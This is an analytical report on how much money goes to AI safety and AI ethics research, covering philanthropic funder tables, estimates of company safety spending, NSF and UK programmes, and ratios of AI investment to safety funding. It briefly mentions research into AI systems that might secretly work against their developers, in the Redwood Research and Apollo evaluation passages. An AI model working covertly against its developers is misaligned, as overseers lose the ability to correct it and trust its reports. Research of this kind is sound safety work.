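Both philanthropic totals come from adding up a table of 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a website where donors pay for projects directly, and it appears in its own table. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses from public information. It counts AI safety broadly, so the totals include policy work, training courses and career-change grants as well as research.

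Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Astralis pools money from more than a dozen of them, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as a way to distribute donations from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses a panel of evaluators to advise several donors at once, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps.

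| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
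| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly projections from part of the year |

Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics. But in a September post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's work on both subjects says the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion just to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Biosecurity is counted separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026.

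The 2025 entry may be too high. Manifund reached $409 million by adding grants from Coefficient Giving's AI fund ($324.3 million) to grants from a second fund for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's own figure for its AI work that year is $351 million. Using that figure would lower the 2025 total for all funders to about $508 million.

The $1 billion is also a forecast of commitments, some of which will take years to pay out. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. The largest grant, $160 million, will set up an alignment research organisation called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. When he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, Irving complained that alignment was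 under-resourced. Resolution has about four times as much money as the institute's Alignment Project.

Outsiders can trace only about half of the forecast $1 billion. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database showed about $287 million for 2026. Manifund noticed that three large awards were missing: the grants to Resolution and Redwood, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. Adding those brings the total to about $527 million. The rest must be grants that Coefficient Giving has not yet published or made.

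### How firm is the 2026 total?

Several of the other 2026 entries are closer to hopes than to budgets. A more cautious version would use these figures instead:

- $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, roughly the sum it said in June that it was finalising for "AI resilience"
- $75 million for Longview, the amount it says it directed to all causes in 2025
- $30 million for Macroscopic, the same as in 2025
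- $60 million for Astralis, which it had already raised by August
- $25 million for AISTOF, the estimate in Manifund's own grants database

These changes remove $370 million and leave about $1.48 billion. This cautious total is still 2.6 times the 2025 figure, so the growth doesn't depend on the least certain entries.

The table counts some money twice. It includes both the $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving gave over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and BlueDot's own grants. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, since BlueDot and the three other smallest funders account for only $33 million of the 2026 total.

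Adding the amounts grantees report to the amounts funders report would be a worse error, because it would count some grants twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a safety research organisation, covers commitments made in 2025. The organisation's main backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, so most of the $30 million is probably in the table already.

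Recommended grants can also shrink before payment. SFF announced $64.58 million for its main 2026 round, then cut the figure to $63.13 million within weeks. It publicly withdrew one recommendation after a small advance had gone out.

The table also omits some funding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, which Manifund mentions in its notes but doesn't include in its totals. Astralis has no 2025 entry, although it raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. These omissions lower the 2025 total somewhat, which partly offsets the possible excess in Coefficient Giving's entry.

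### A few donors, and a recent rise

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total. Its share of the expected 2026 total is 54%, or about two thirds if the cautious estimate is more accurate.

There are fewer major donors than major funders. SFF's giving nearly doubled in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second donor and put in $29 million. Tallinn contributed $34.1 million to its main round, about what SFF recommended in all of 2025. Moskovitz also planned to give roughly $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, alongside Tallinn. A researcher with grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone may appear to have three independent supporters but rely heavily on two people.

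Coefficient Giving has been trying to widen its donor base. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started. That was more than double the previous year's amount and up to a fifth of its total giving for all causes. These donors' share of its AI grants could be higher or lower.

Overviews written before 2025 describe a much smaller field. Longterm Wiki (2026), a largely machine-written reference site, quotes one from the online forum LessWrong that estimated Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 12% of its giving. That averages $42 million a year over the eight years to 2024. SFF gave $33 million to all its causes in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year.

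Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone, which would be half of the $336 million. Its giving did rise quickly, but the two figures probably also cover different things. Transformer put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at only about $12 million. The $168 million, which also covers security and field-building, is 14 times as large. Comparing an old, narrow estimate with a recent, broad one would exaggerate the growth, so the safest comparison is Coefficient Giving's own series: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

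Not every source of money has grown. The Long-Term Future Fund gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026, and a smaller successor replaced it. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived, and the pledge no longer appears on the foundation's website.

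### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new entrant. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that OpenAI's non-profit made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) dates this pledge to 24 March 2026.

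By late September, about halfway through the year, the foundation had promised most of the money but paid out only a fifth of it. Manifund takes the later figures from Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication.

| Stage | Amount, all programmes |
|---|---|
| One-year goal, from March 2026 | At least $1 billion |
| Seven announced commitments | $815 million |
| Approved grant agreements | Over $750 million |
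| Money paid out | Nearly $200 million |

The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal, so it needs only about $250 million more in signed agreements by March 2027. It could meet the goal before paying out most of the money. This is normal for multi-year grants, but a funding ratio for 2026 should use the amount paid.

Most of the $1 billion isn't for safety. The foundation set aside $250 million in May to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets. These three programmes total at least $425 million. If the $815 million includes all of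 them, no more than about $390 million is left for Alzheimer's research, AI resilience and everything else.

Taylor describes AI resilience as covering biosecurity, AI's effects on children, and "AI model safety", which means independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting failures. The foundation has since added cybersecurity. Only model safety clearly matches what most researchers call AI safety research, though some of the work on children and cybersecurity might qualify too.

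In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Model safety could receive most of that money or only a small part, so Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is one of the least well supported in its table.

Much larger sums may follow. Taylor mentions an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, with no split between them. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would donate 5% of the company to a new public-benefit fund, and its seven founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. La Nación calculates that the fund would hold $100 billion if investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Anthropic has suggested that the money could help workers displaced by AI, perhaps through direct payments, but it has not published a detailed plan. None of this money can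 be counted as safety funding yet, but if 1% of the $100 billion went to safety research, that would match Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

### What companies spend on their own safety work

Most AI companies don't publish how much they spend on internal safety work. System cards, the documents that come with new models, describe safety tests but usually not what they cost. Companies sometimes promise a share of their computing power to safety instead. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. OpenAI now has far more computing, so the 2023 promise is a poor guide to its current safety spending.

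An outsider can still estimate safety spending from the number of staff, the cost of each and the computing they use. The estimate below covers OpenAI and Anthropic because Stanford HAI gives their combined computing bill for 2025 as $23.1 billion. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to give a wide range, and neither company has confirmed them.

| Assumption or result | Low case | High case |
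|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the two companies together | 200 | 800 |
| Full yearly cost per person, including shares and benefits | $700,000 | $1.5 million |
| Staff cost | $140 million | $1.2 billion |
| Safety's share of computing | 1% | 5% |
| Computing cost | $231 million | $1.155 billion |
| Total for a year | $371 million | $2.36 billion |

The cost per person is the easiest input to check. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the small organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds, offers software engineers $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Leading AI companies usually pay more, much of it in shares, and also have to cover benefits and office space. The UK AI Security Institute's average budget of £60 million for just over 100 technical staff is nearly £600,000 (a little under $800,000) each. That includes grants, testing and administration, so the low case looks reasonable for a company that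 pays better but has fewer other things to fund.

The computing share is a much weaker input and has a larger effect on the estimate. Each extra percentage point adds $231 million, as much as hiring 330 more people at the low-case cost. If the two companies gave safety a fifth of their 2025 computing, it would cost $4.6 billion, nearly twice the high-case total. Safety researchers might use very little computing if they mostly read and write code, but could use a great deal if they retrain large models to see whether a harmful behavior disappears.

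The result also depends on which employees count as safety staff. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably. Customers will pay for the improvement, and the same work may stop the model from deleting files without permission. A narrow count would exclude the team's work as product development. A broad count could include it, along with the work of staff who block abusive users and guard the company's models against theft. The high case would be too low under such a broad definition.

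The low case is about two thirds of what philanthropic funders gave in 2025, and the high case is about four times as much as they gave. The estimate therefore does not show whether companies or philanthropic funders spend more. It also omits Google DeepMind, Meta and every other developer. A company could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many safety staff it has and what share of its computing they use, even if it kept salaries and total costs private.

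Outside assessments may make some of this work easier to see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's safety work from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will send a team of six for four months. That is two years of one person's work, or $1.4 million to $3 million at the staff costs assumed above. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

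OpenAI will supply the computing for Apollo's tests. Apollo has also received philanthropic grants, including from a foundation set up by the German investor Jan Beckers. If grants pay for the researchers and OpenAI pays for the computing, part of the cost of the tests could appear in a philanthropic total and the rest in OpenAI's computing bill, and neither figure would include the full cost.

### Company money for outside researchers

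AI companies also support researchers they don't employ. The best-known joint effort is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which had distributed most of its roughly $10 million by the end of 2025. It announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. The forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. Manifund interprets this as a sign that the fund is winding down.

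Nvidia made the largest pledge on 13 October 2026, promising computing that it valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge covers five years, so it averages $50 million a year, nearly two thirds of the UK AI Security Institute's average yearly budget before its latest increase. But Nvidia chose the valuation, and the price of using a particular chip tends to fall as newer ones appear. If Nvidia priced all five years at 2026 rates, the later years' computing could be worth much less on the open market.

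Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. The fund covers researchers' hours, fees for using AI models, conference costs and the time of experts on Mercor's own platform. Any money spent on those experts goes back to Mercor as business. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and the fund excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, which would often be Mercor's competitors.

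Google DeepMind, its charitable sister organisation Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation are jointly offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI systems working together, with individual awards of up to $1 million. Companies also contribute to government programmes, as OpenAI did with £5.6 million for the Alignment Project. Apart from Nvidia's pledge, no published figure shows a company giving more than about $10 million to any of these programmes. Unless companies make large unannounced gifts, they probably spend far more on their own safety teams than on safety work elsewhere.

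### Investment in companies that sell safety products

Some safety work happens in for-profit companies. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a start-up with its own software for analysing what happens inside AI models. Halcyon Futures helps launch non-profits and companies in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It offers non-profits grants of up to $3 million and usually invests up to $5 million in companies. It says the organisations it helped have since raised $500 million. That figure mixes donations with investments and safety with other fields, so it can't be used on either side of a funding ratio.

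Venture capital for safety companies should be listed separately from other safety funding. Stanford HAI's count of private AI investment probably includes all but the smallest safety start-ups, so adding their deals to safety funding would put the same money on both sides of the ratio. Investors also expect these companies to sell something, which will steer them towards problems that customers will pay to solve. A company might find many buyers for software that catches an AI agent leaking passwords, but few for research into how a future model might deceive its developers.

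Coefficient Giving's investments are harder to classify. It has begun to buy stakes in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

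If Coefficient Giving invests $10 million in a company that makes monitoring software, Stanford HAI may record the deal as private investment. Coefficient Giving won't get the $10 million back, so for its own budget the investment is equivalent to a grant. If the company does safety research, it is reasonable to count the $10 million as philanthropic safety funding, as long as it is subtracted from the private investment total. The value of the shares should not count as safety funding, because it goes to a malaria charity, which will spend any profit on mosquito nets.

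## How much money goes to AI ethics research, and who provides it?

Nobody publishes an agreed total for AI ethics research funding. Public funding is best documented in the United States and Britain. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spends perhaps $16 million a year on fairness research, according to an old estimate, and Britain's two main programmes on responsible AI spend about £10 million a year. Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years, but their first joint grants went largely to advocacy, journalism and community projects.

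### Why there is no total

AI ethics researchers work in many kinds of university department. If an algorithm decides welfare claims, for example, a lawyer may study whether claimants can appeal, a sociologist may study how the algorithm changes caseworkers' jobs, and a computer scientist may study whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people. A search for AI grants will probably find the computer scientist's project but may well miss the other two.

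Larger technical grants also pay for some ethics work. If a hospital wins £2 million to build a diagnostic tool and spends £100,000 of it checking that the tool works equally well for all patients, the public record will show £2 million for medical AI and nothing for ethics.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main research funder, doesn't list ethics funding separately, even in its plans. Its AI strategy has six priority areas, one of which combines safety, assurance, explainability and bias mitigation with social measures for responsible use. The strategy gives no figure for this area's share of UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI. A figure for the area would still miss some of the work, because explainable AI also appears under technology development.

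Counting everything labelled "responsible AI" would make the total too high, because some of that money supports product development rather than research on the ethics of AI. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* describes support for more than 116 businesses and research organisations that are developing AI products, some of them for medical imaging. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists a fellowship for software that supports sustainable banana processing.

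### Fairness research at the NSF

The Federation of American Scientists came closest to measuring the share of AI research funding that goes to fairness. In its sample of grants from the NSF's computing directorate, that share was about 2% a year between 2018 and 2022. If the NSF's other directorates gave the same share, the agency spent around $16 million a year on fairness research.

The 2% is a rough guide to size, and it showed no obvious growth even though NSF officials were emphasising trustworthy AI more in their speeches and strategies. It does not cover all AI ethics research, because the federation counted only projects to make AI models less biased. A study of workplace surveillance, or of who should answer for an AI system's mistakes, would not have qualified. The federation also left out the NSF's directorate for social and behavioural sciences, which would have funded some of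 that research.

The total depends most on whether privacy research is included. By 2022 privacy received over 6% of the computing directorate's AI money, so fairness and privacy together received about 8%, four times as much as fairness alone. Including privacy is debatable because much of the work is on training models without exposing people's data, which could count as security research. NSF (2021) told applicants with ideas on differential privacy, a way of hiding individuals within a dataset, to apply to its cybersecurity programme instead of its fairness programme.

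The fairness programme, Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, was a joint scheme with Amazon. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reports that each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years. The NSF's half averages just over $3 million a year, about a fifth of the estimated $16 million, so most fairness money probably came through ordinary grants.

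In the last call for proposals, which closed in August 2021, researchers could ask for $600,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The NSF expected to fund 10 to 12 projects with a total of $7.6 million. In 2022 it announced the programme's final awards, worth up to $9.5 million, for 13 projects. A team at Bowling Green State University would study the risk scores used in juvenile justice, and one at the University of Illinois would work on speech recognition that serves a wider range of speakers.

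### American cuts since 2025

The NSF began cancelling active grants in large numbers in April 2025. It objected to work that gave some groups preference over others, and it said research on misinformation was no longer a priority. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, claimed savings of $233 million from 402 cancelled grants, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Two researchers later counted more than 1,400 cancelled grants, worth more than $1 billion in total, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025).

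Neither count has a separate figure for AI ethics. Fairness research is clearly vulnerable to cuts, since it concerns how technology treats different groups of people. One cancelled grant paid for work on using AI tools to reduce bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. The grant may have been for BRIMI, a University of Connecticut project on the same subject that won a 2022 NSF-Amazon award, but I can't confirm this.

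The official records are also incomplete. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks cancelled federal grants, found 19 new NSF terminations in April and May 2026. The NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025, and grants that the government suspends without formally ending don't appear in the data.

Some of the NSF's institutes for trustworthy AI have fared better than others. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) launched in May 2023 with $20 million from the NSF and the standards agency NIST (TRAILS, 2025). It involves members of the public in research on how AI should work. In August 2026 it was still making grants, awarding just over $515,000 to five projects (Ventsias, 2026). One aims to make autonomous drones safer, and another to help local governments with AI policy.

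Another institute, AI2ES, lost its federal funding in 2025. Its researchers worked with the University of Oklahoma's Amy McGovern to apply AI to weather problems. FedScoop quotes a former government meteorologist who valued the institute's efforts to make AI forecasts that forecasters would understand and trust. Riddle (2025) notes in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project* that the administration had promised to invest more in AI at the time.

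In August 2025 the NSF also announced $20 million for a new institute, led by Brown University, that will develop trustworthy AI assistants, according to the University of New Mexico (2025), a partner. That month the NSF also awarded $75 million to the research institute Ai2 to build open AI models. The NSF still funds work labelled trustworthy AI, but these awards are more for building better systems than for studying the harm that existing ones do.

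### Responsible AI in Britain

Responsible AI UK, led by the University of Southampton, began with £31 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023). The programme now puts its UKRI funding at £35 million. That averages about £9 million a year if the programme lasts four years, as UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* states, or £7 million a year if it lasts five, as King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* states.

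The £12 million went to projects on AI in health and social care, policing, finance and other areas. By January 2026 the programme had put over £17 million into projects. That month it announced 11 grants on subjects such as AI's effect on the gender pay gap. The grants totalled roughly £200,000, an average of about £18,000 each, though the headline of Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* (2026) reads as if each were worth £200,000.

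The second programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), funds research in the arts, humanities and social sciences. The University of Edinburgh leads it with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* gives a planned budget of £15.9 million through 2028, or roughly £2.5 million a year. The budget includes £3.5 million for three projects that try out responsible AI in live music, the arts and environmental governance. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* now lists an end date of May 2029 and gives the programme's earlier name as "Enabling a responsible ecosystem", so anyone compiling a total from old announcements could easily count it twice.

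### The Humanity AI foundations

The largest pledge, $500 million, comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network. It launched on 14 October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and security.

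The $500 million pledge averages $100 million a year. The coalition has a pooled fund, but each foundation also makes its own grants in one or more of the five areas. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which of Ford's or Mellon's grants count towards the pledge, or which the foundations would have made anyway.

In May 2026 the pooled fund announced more than $18 million in grants, but it had awarded only $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that will hold discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. The other $10 million was for an open call for community-led projects, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September.

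From the grant descriptions in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, I estimate that about a quarter of the $8 million is mainly for research or policy analysis. That money went to the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI and the Council on Foreign Relations. Other grantees train journalists, campaign for civil liberties or advise colleges. If the whole pledge were divided the same way, around $25 million a year would go to research, but that is a guess based on only a dozen grantees.

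| Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-Amazon fairness programme | About $20 million, half from Amazon | Awards from 2020 to 2022 | Technical research on fairness | Ended |
| TRAILS | $20 million | From May 2023 | Public participation and trust in AI | Making grants in August 2026 |
| Brown-led NSF institute | $20 million | From August 2025 | Trustworthy AI assistants | New |
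| Responsible AI UK | £35 million | Four or five years from 2023 | Responsible AI across many sectors | Running |
| BRAID | £15.9 million | October 2022 to May 2029 | Arts, humanities and social science research | Running under a new name |
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged | Five years from October 2025 | AI's effects on society, including advocacy | $8 million in pooled grants by May 2026 |

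The European Union also funds projects on trustworthy AI, through its Horizon Europe research programme, so these six are far from a world total.

### Company money

Amazon paid for about half of the NSF's fairness programme while selling the kinds of product the researchers studied. An executive from the division behind its Alexa voice assistant welcomed the 2022 awards, one of which funded research on speech recognition. The worry is that researchers who hope for another grant will avoid questions or findings that embarrass the company.

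The programme's rules would have made it hard for Amazon to keep money from a particular critic. The NSF chose the winners without Amazon. The company's employees could not join a project on its behalf, although a professor with a second job at Amazon could take part in a university role.

They left Amazon able to influence which subjects got money. Amazon had agreed to support computational research, and every project needed a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. A team with a method for making face recognition more accurate for dark-skinned people would have fitted well, but a team that wanted to study whether police should use face recognition at all would have struggled to qualify. The NSF might have set the same conditions without Amazon, so they don't prove that Amazon influenced the choice of subjects.

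It is hard to establish whether company money changes findings, because companies may pick researchers who already think well of their products. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be a fairer test than comparing funded and unfunded researchers. But it requires good records of who paid for what, and the NSF's are incomplete. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says the budgets in its award list leave out Amazon's contribution. The list therefore omits about half of the programme's money.

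The best argument for involving companies is that they have data and systems that outsiders lack. A university team can test a hiring tool on invented CVs, but only the company knows how the tool scored real applicants. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* adds that companies can apply results faster if the research concerns real data and systems. I find this a convincing argument for access, but a company can provide access without paying for the research. BRAID's fellows, for example, work with organisations such as Microsoft and the BBC in a publicly funded programme.

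### Do safety and ethics compete for money?

Some ethics researchers argue that concern about future AI disasters draws money away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers tend to reply that advanced AI could do far more damage, and that many of their donors would not have funded fairness research instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the two fields as competing for scarce funding.

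There is little sign that AI safety and AI ethics compete directly for foundation money. Safety has much more philanthropic money, but none of Humanity AI's ten members is among the nine largest funders in Manifund's table of safety giving. If Coefficient Giving cut its alignment grants, there is no particular reason to think the money would go to AI Now or to a study of hiring algorithms. The two fields could still compete indirectly, for instance if new donors hear mainly about safety and never consider ethics.

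The American public data don't show one field displacing the other either. In the Federation of American Scientists' sample, the shares for robustness and fairness both stayed roughly level. Robustness and interpretability together received far more than fairness, but if privacy is counted with fairness, the gap had closed by 2022. The 2025 cancellations were a more obvious threat to ethics research, and the NSF justified them by objecting to the research topics, not by saying safety needed the money.

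Competition for funding between AI safety and ethics research is more plausible in Britain, where one government funds both. The UK AI Security Institute's budget averages £60 million a year, about six times what Responsible AI UK and BRAID receive together, though the institute also tests models and advises ministers. The gap suggests that the government gives safety a higher priority, but it does not show that the institute took money from ethics. Responsible AI UK's funding rose from £31 million to £35 million after the institute opened. UKRI's new strategy could make competition more direct, because bias and safety researchers will apply for money within the same priority area.

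## How large is the gap, and how far can the figure be trusted?

In 2025, investors put about 500 times as much money into American AI companies as philanthropic funders gave to AI safety. Other ways of counting the money for that year give ratios as low as 70 to 1 or as high as 1,600 to 1. Investment is far larger than safety funding on all of these counts, but the ratio depends heavily on what each total includes.

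### Stanford's comparison

Stanford HAI calls US public investment in AI "modest compared to private-sector spending". It cites $20.4 billion in government AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, compared with $285.9 billion from private investors in 2025 alone. The private figure is about 14 times the public one.

That ratio compares twelve years of public money with one year of private money. Using the government's yearly average of $1.7 billion instead gives 168 to 1. But that average understates recent spending, because public money for AI grew quickly. Agencies awarded about $5.86 billion in 2024, and using that year alone gives 49 to 1.

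Private investment grew even faster, so comparing figures from the same year would shrink the ratio again. Worldwide private investment in 2024 was $151.5 billion. Even if all of it had gone to American companies, it would have been only 26 times what the US government spent on AI that year.

None of these ratios measures safety funding. Much of the public money went to medical research and other projects that use AI as a tool, and some paid for making AI more capable. In a funding ratio for safety, most of the $20.4 billion would either count as AI investment or be left out.

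Comparing figures from different periods can also make the safety gap look smaller than it is. Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2007. Dividing US private investment in 2025 by that total gives a ratio of 82 to 1, about a sixth of the ratio when both figures cover only 2025.

Stanford HAI's figure of $454.4 million for British public AI contracts in 2024 includes maximum contract values as well as actual spending, so a British version of Stanford's comparison would probably give too low a ratio.

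### Ratios with stated inputs

The ratios below use private investment figures from Stanford HAI, philanthropic funding from Manifund's table of 13 funders, and capital expenditure from Fitzgerald's tally of company forecasts. The UK AI Security Institute's average budget of £60 million is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. The higher of CAISI's published budgets adds $15 million.

| Safety or ethics funding | AI investment | Funding ratio | Mismatch |
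|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic safety giving, 2025: $566 million | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | About 500 to 1 | Funders give in many countries, but the investment is only American |
| Philanthropic safety giving, 2025: $566 million | World private investment, 2025: $344.7 billion | About 610 to 1 | Year and place match, but some grants last several years |
| UK AISI and CAISI budgets: $95 million a year | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | About 3,000 to 1 | Most of the budget is British and probably starts in 2026–27 |
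| NSF grants for robustness and interpretability: $64 million a year | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | About 4,500 to 1 | The grant shares date from 2018 to 2022 |
| NSF grants for fairness: $16 million a year | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | About 18,000 to 1 | The grant shares date from 2018 to 2022 |
| Expected philanthropic safety giving, 2026: $1.85 billion | Planned capex of four companies, 2026: $720–740 billion | 390 to 400 to 1 | Both are forecasts, and capex covers more than AI |
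| Philanthropic giving plus estimated internal safety spending, 2025: $0.94–2.93 billion | US private investment, 2025: $285.9 billion | About 100 to 300 to 1 | The internal estimate covers only OpenAI and Anthropic |

The ratio of 610 to 1 has the best-matched inputs, because both sides cover the world in 2025.

Britain supplies most of the government money counted in the 3,000 to 1 ratio, so it is a poor guide to American policy. Counting only CAISI's budget gives a US ratio of between 19,000 and 29,000 to 1, but that leaves out grants, which probably provide most American public money for safety research. Adding the NSF's $64 million to CAISI's $15 million brings the US ratio to about 3,600 to 1.

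The extra £120 million that the British government announced in October 2026 could lower the ratio for the two institutes from 3,000:1 to about 1,800:1 if it adds about £50 million a year.

The fairness ratio counts only NSF funding. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, and using that amount alone gives a ratio of about 2,900 to 1. If only a quarter of the pledge pays for research, as its first grants suggest, the ratio is more than 11,000 to 1.

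The ratio of capex to philanthropic safety funding seems to be falling. Major technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, around 740 times that year's philanthropic safety giving. The 2026 ratio is about half as large, because funders expect to give more than three times as much while capex has grown by roughly 70%. With the cautious estimate of $1.48 billion in giving for 2026, the ratio is 490 to 500 to 1, still clearly lower than in 2025. However, the capex figures for the two years come from different counts, and more than half of the expected giving depends on Coefficient Giving's forecast.

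It is too early to calculate the equivalent ratio for private investment in 2026. AI companies raised $226 billion in the first quarter, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), and OpenAI's $122 billion round made up more than half of it. Multiplying the first-quarter total by four gives $904 billion for the year and a ratio of about 490 to 1. If the OpenAI round is not repeated and other investment continues at the same pace, the year's total is $538 billion and the ratio is about 290 to 1.

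### Deciding what counts as safety research

Under a narrower definition of safety research, less funding counts and the ratio is higher. Estimates of annual NSF funding are $20 million on the narrowest definition, and $64 million and $144 million on broader ones. US private investment is roughly 14,000, 4,500 and 2,000 times these amounts.

Estimates of philanthropic funding differ for the same reason. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers only research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and by design excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Manifund's table is broader and generally counts all of a specialist funder's giving, so BlueDot's total includes some biosecurity grants. Lightcone Commons' total probably includes $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events. Few researchers would call the site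 AI safety research, although better forecasts may help people prepare for AI risks.

Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour, and presented it partly as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT, which helped set off the investment boom. Counting work like this as safety research lowers the ratio of private investment to safety funding, and counting it as product development raises it. Splitting the cost in half would be a reasonable but arbitrary compromise.

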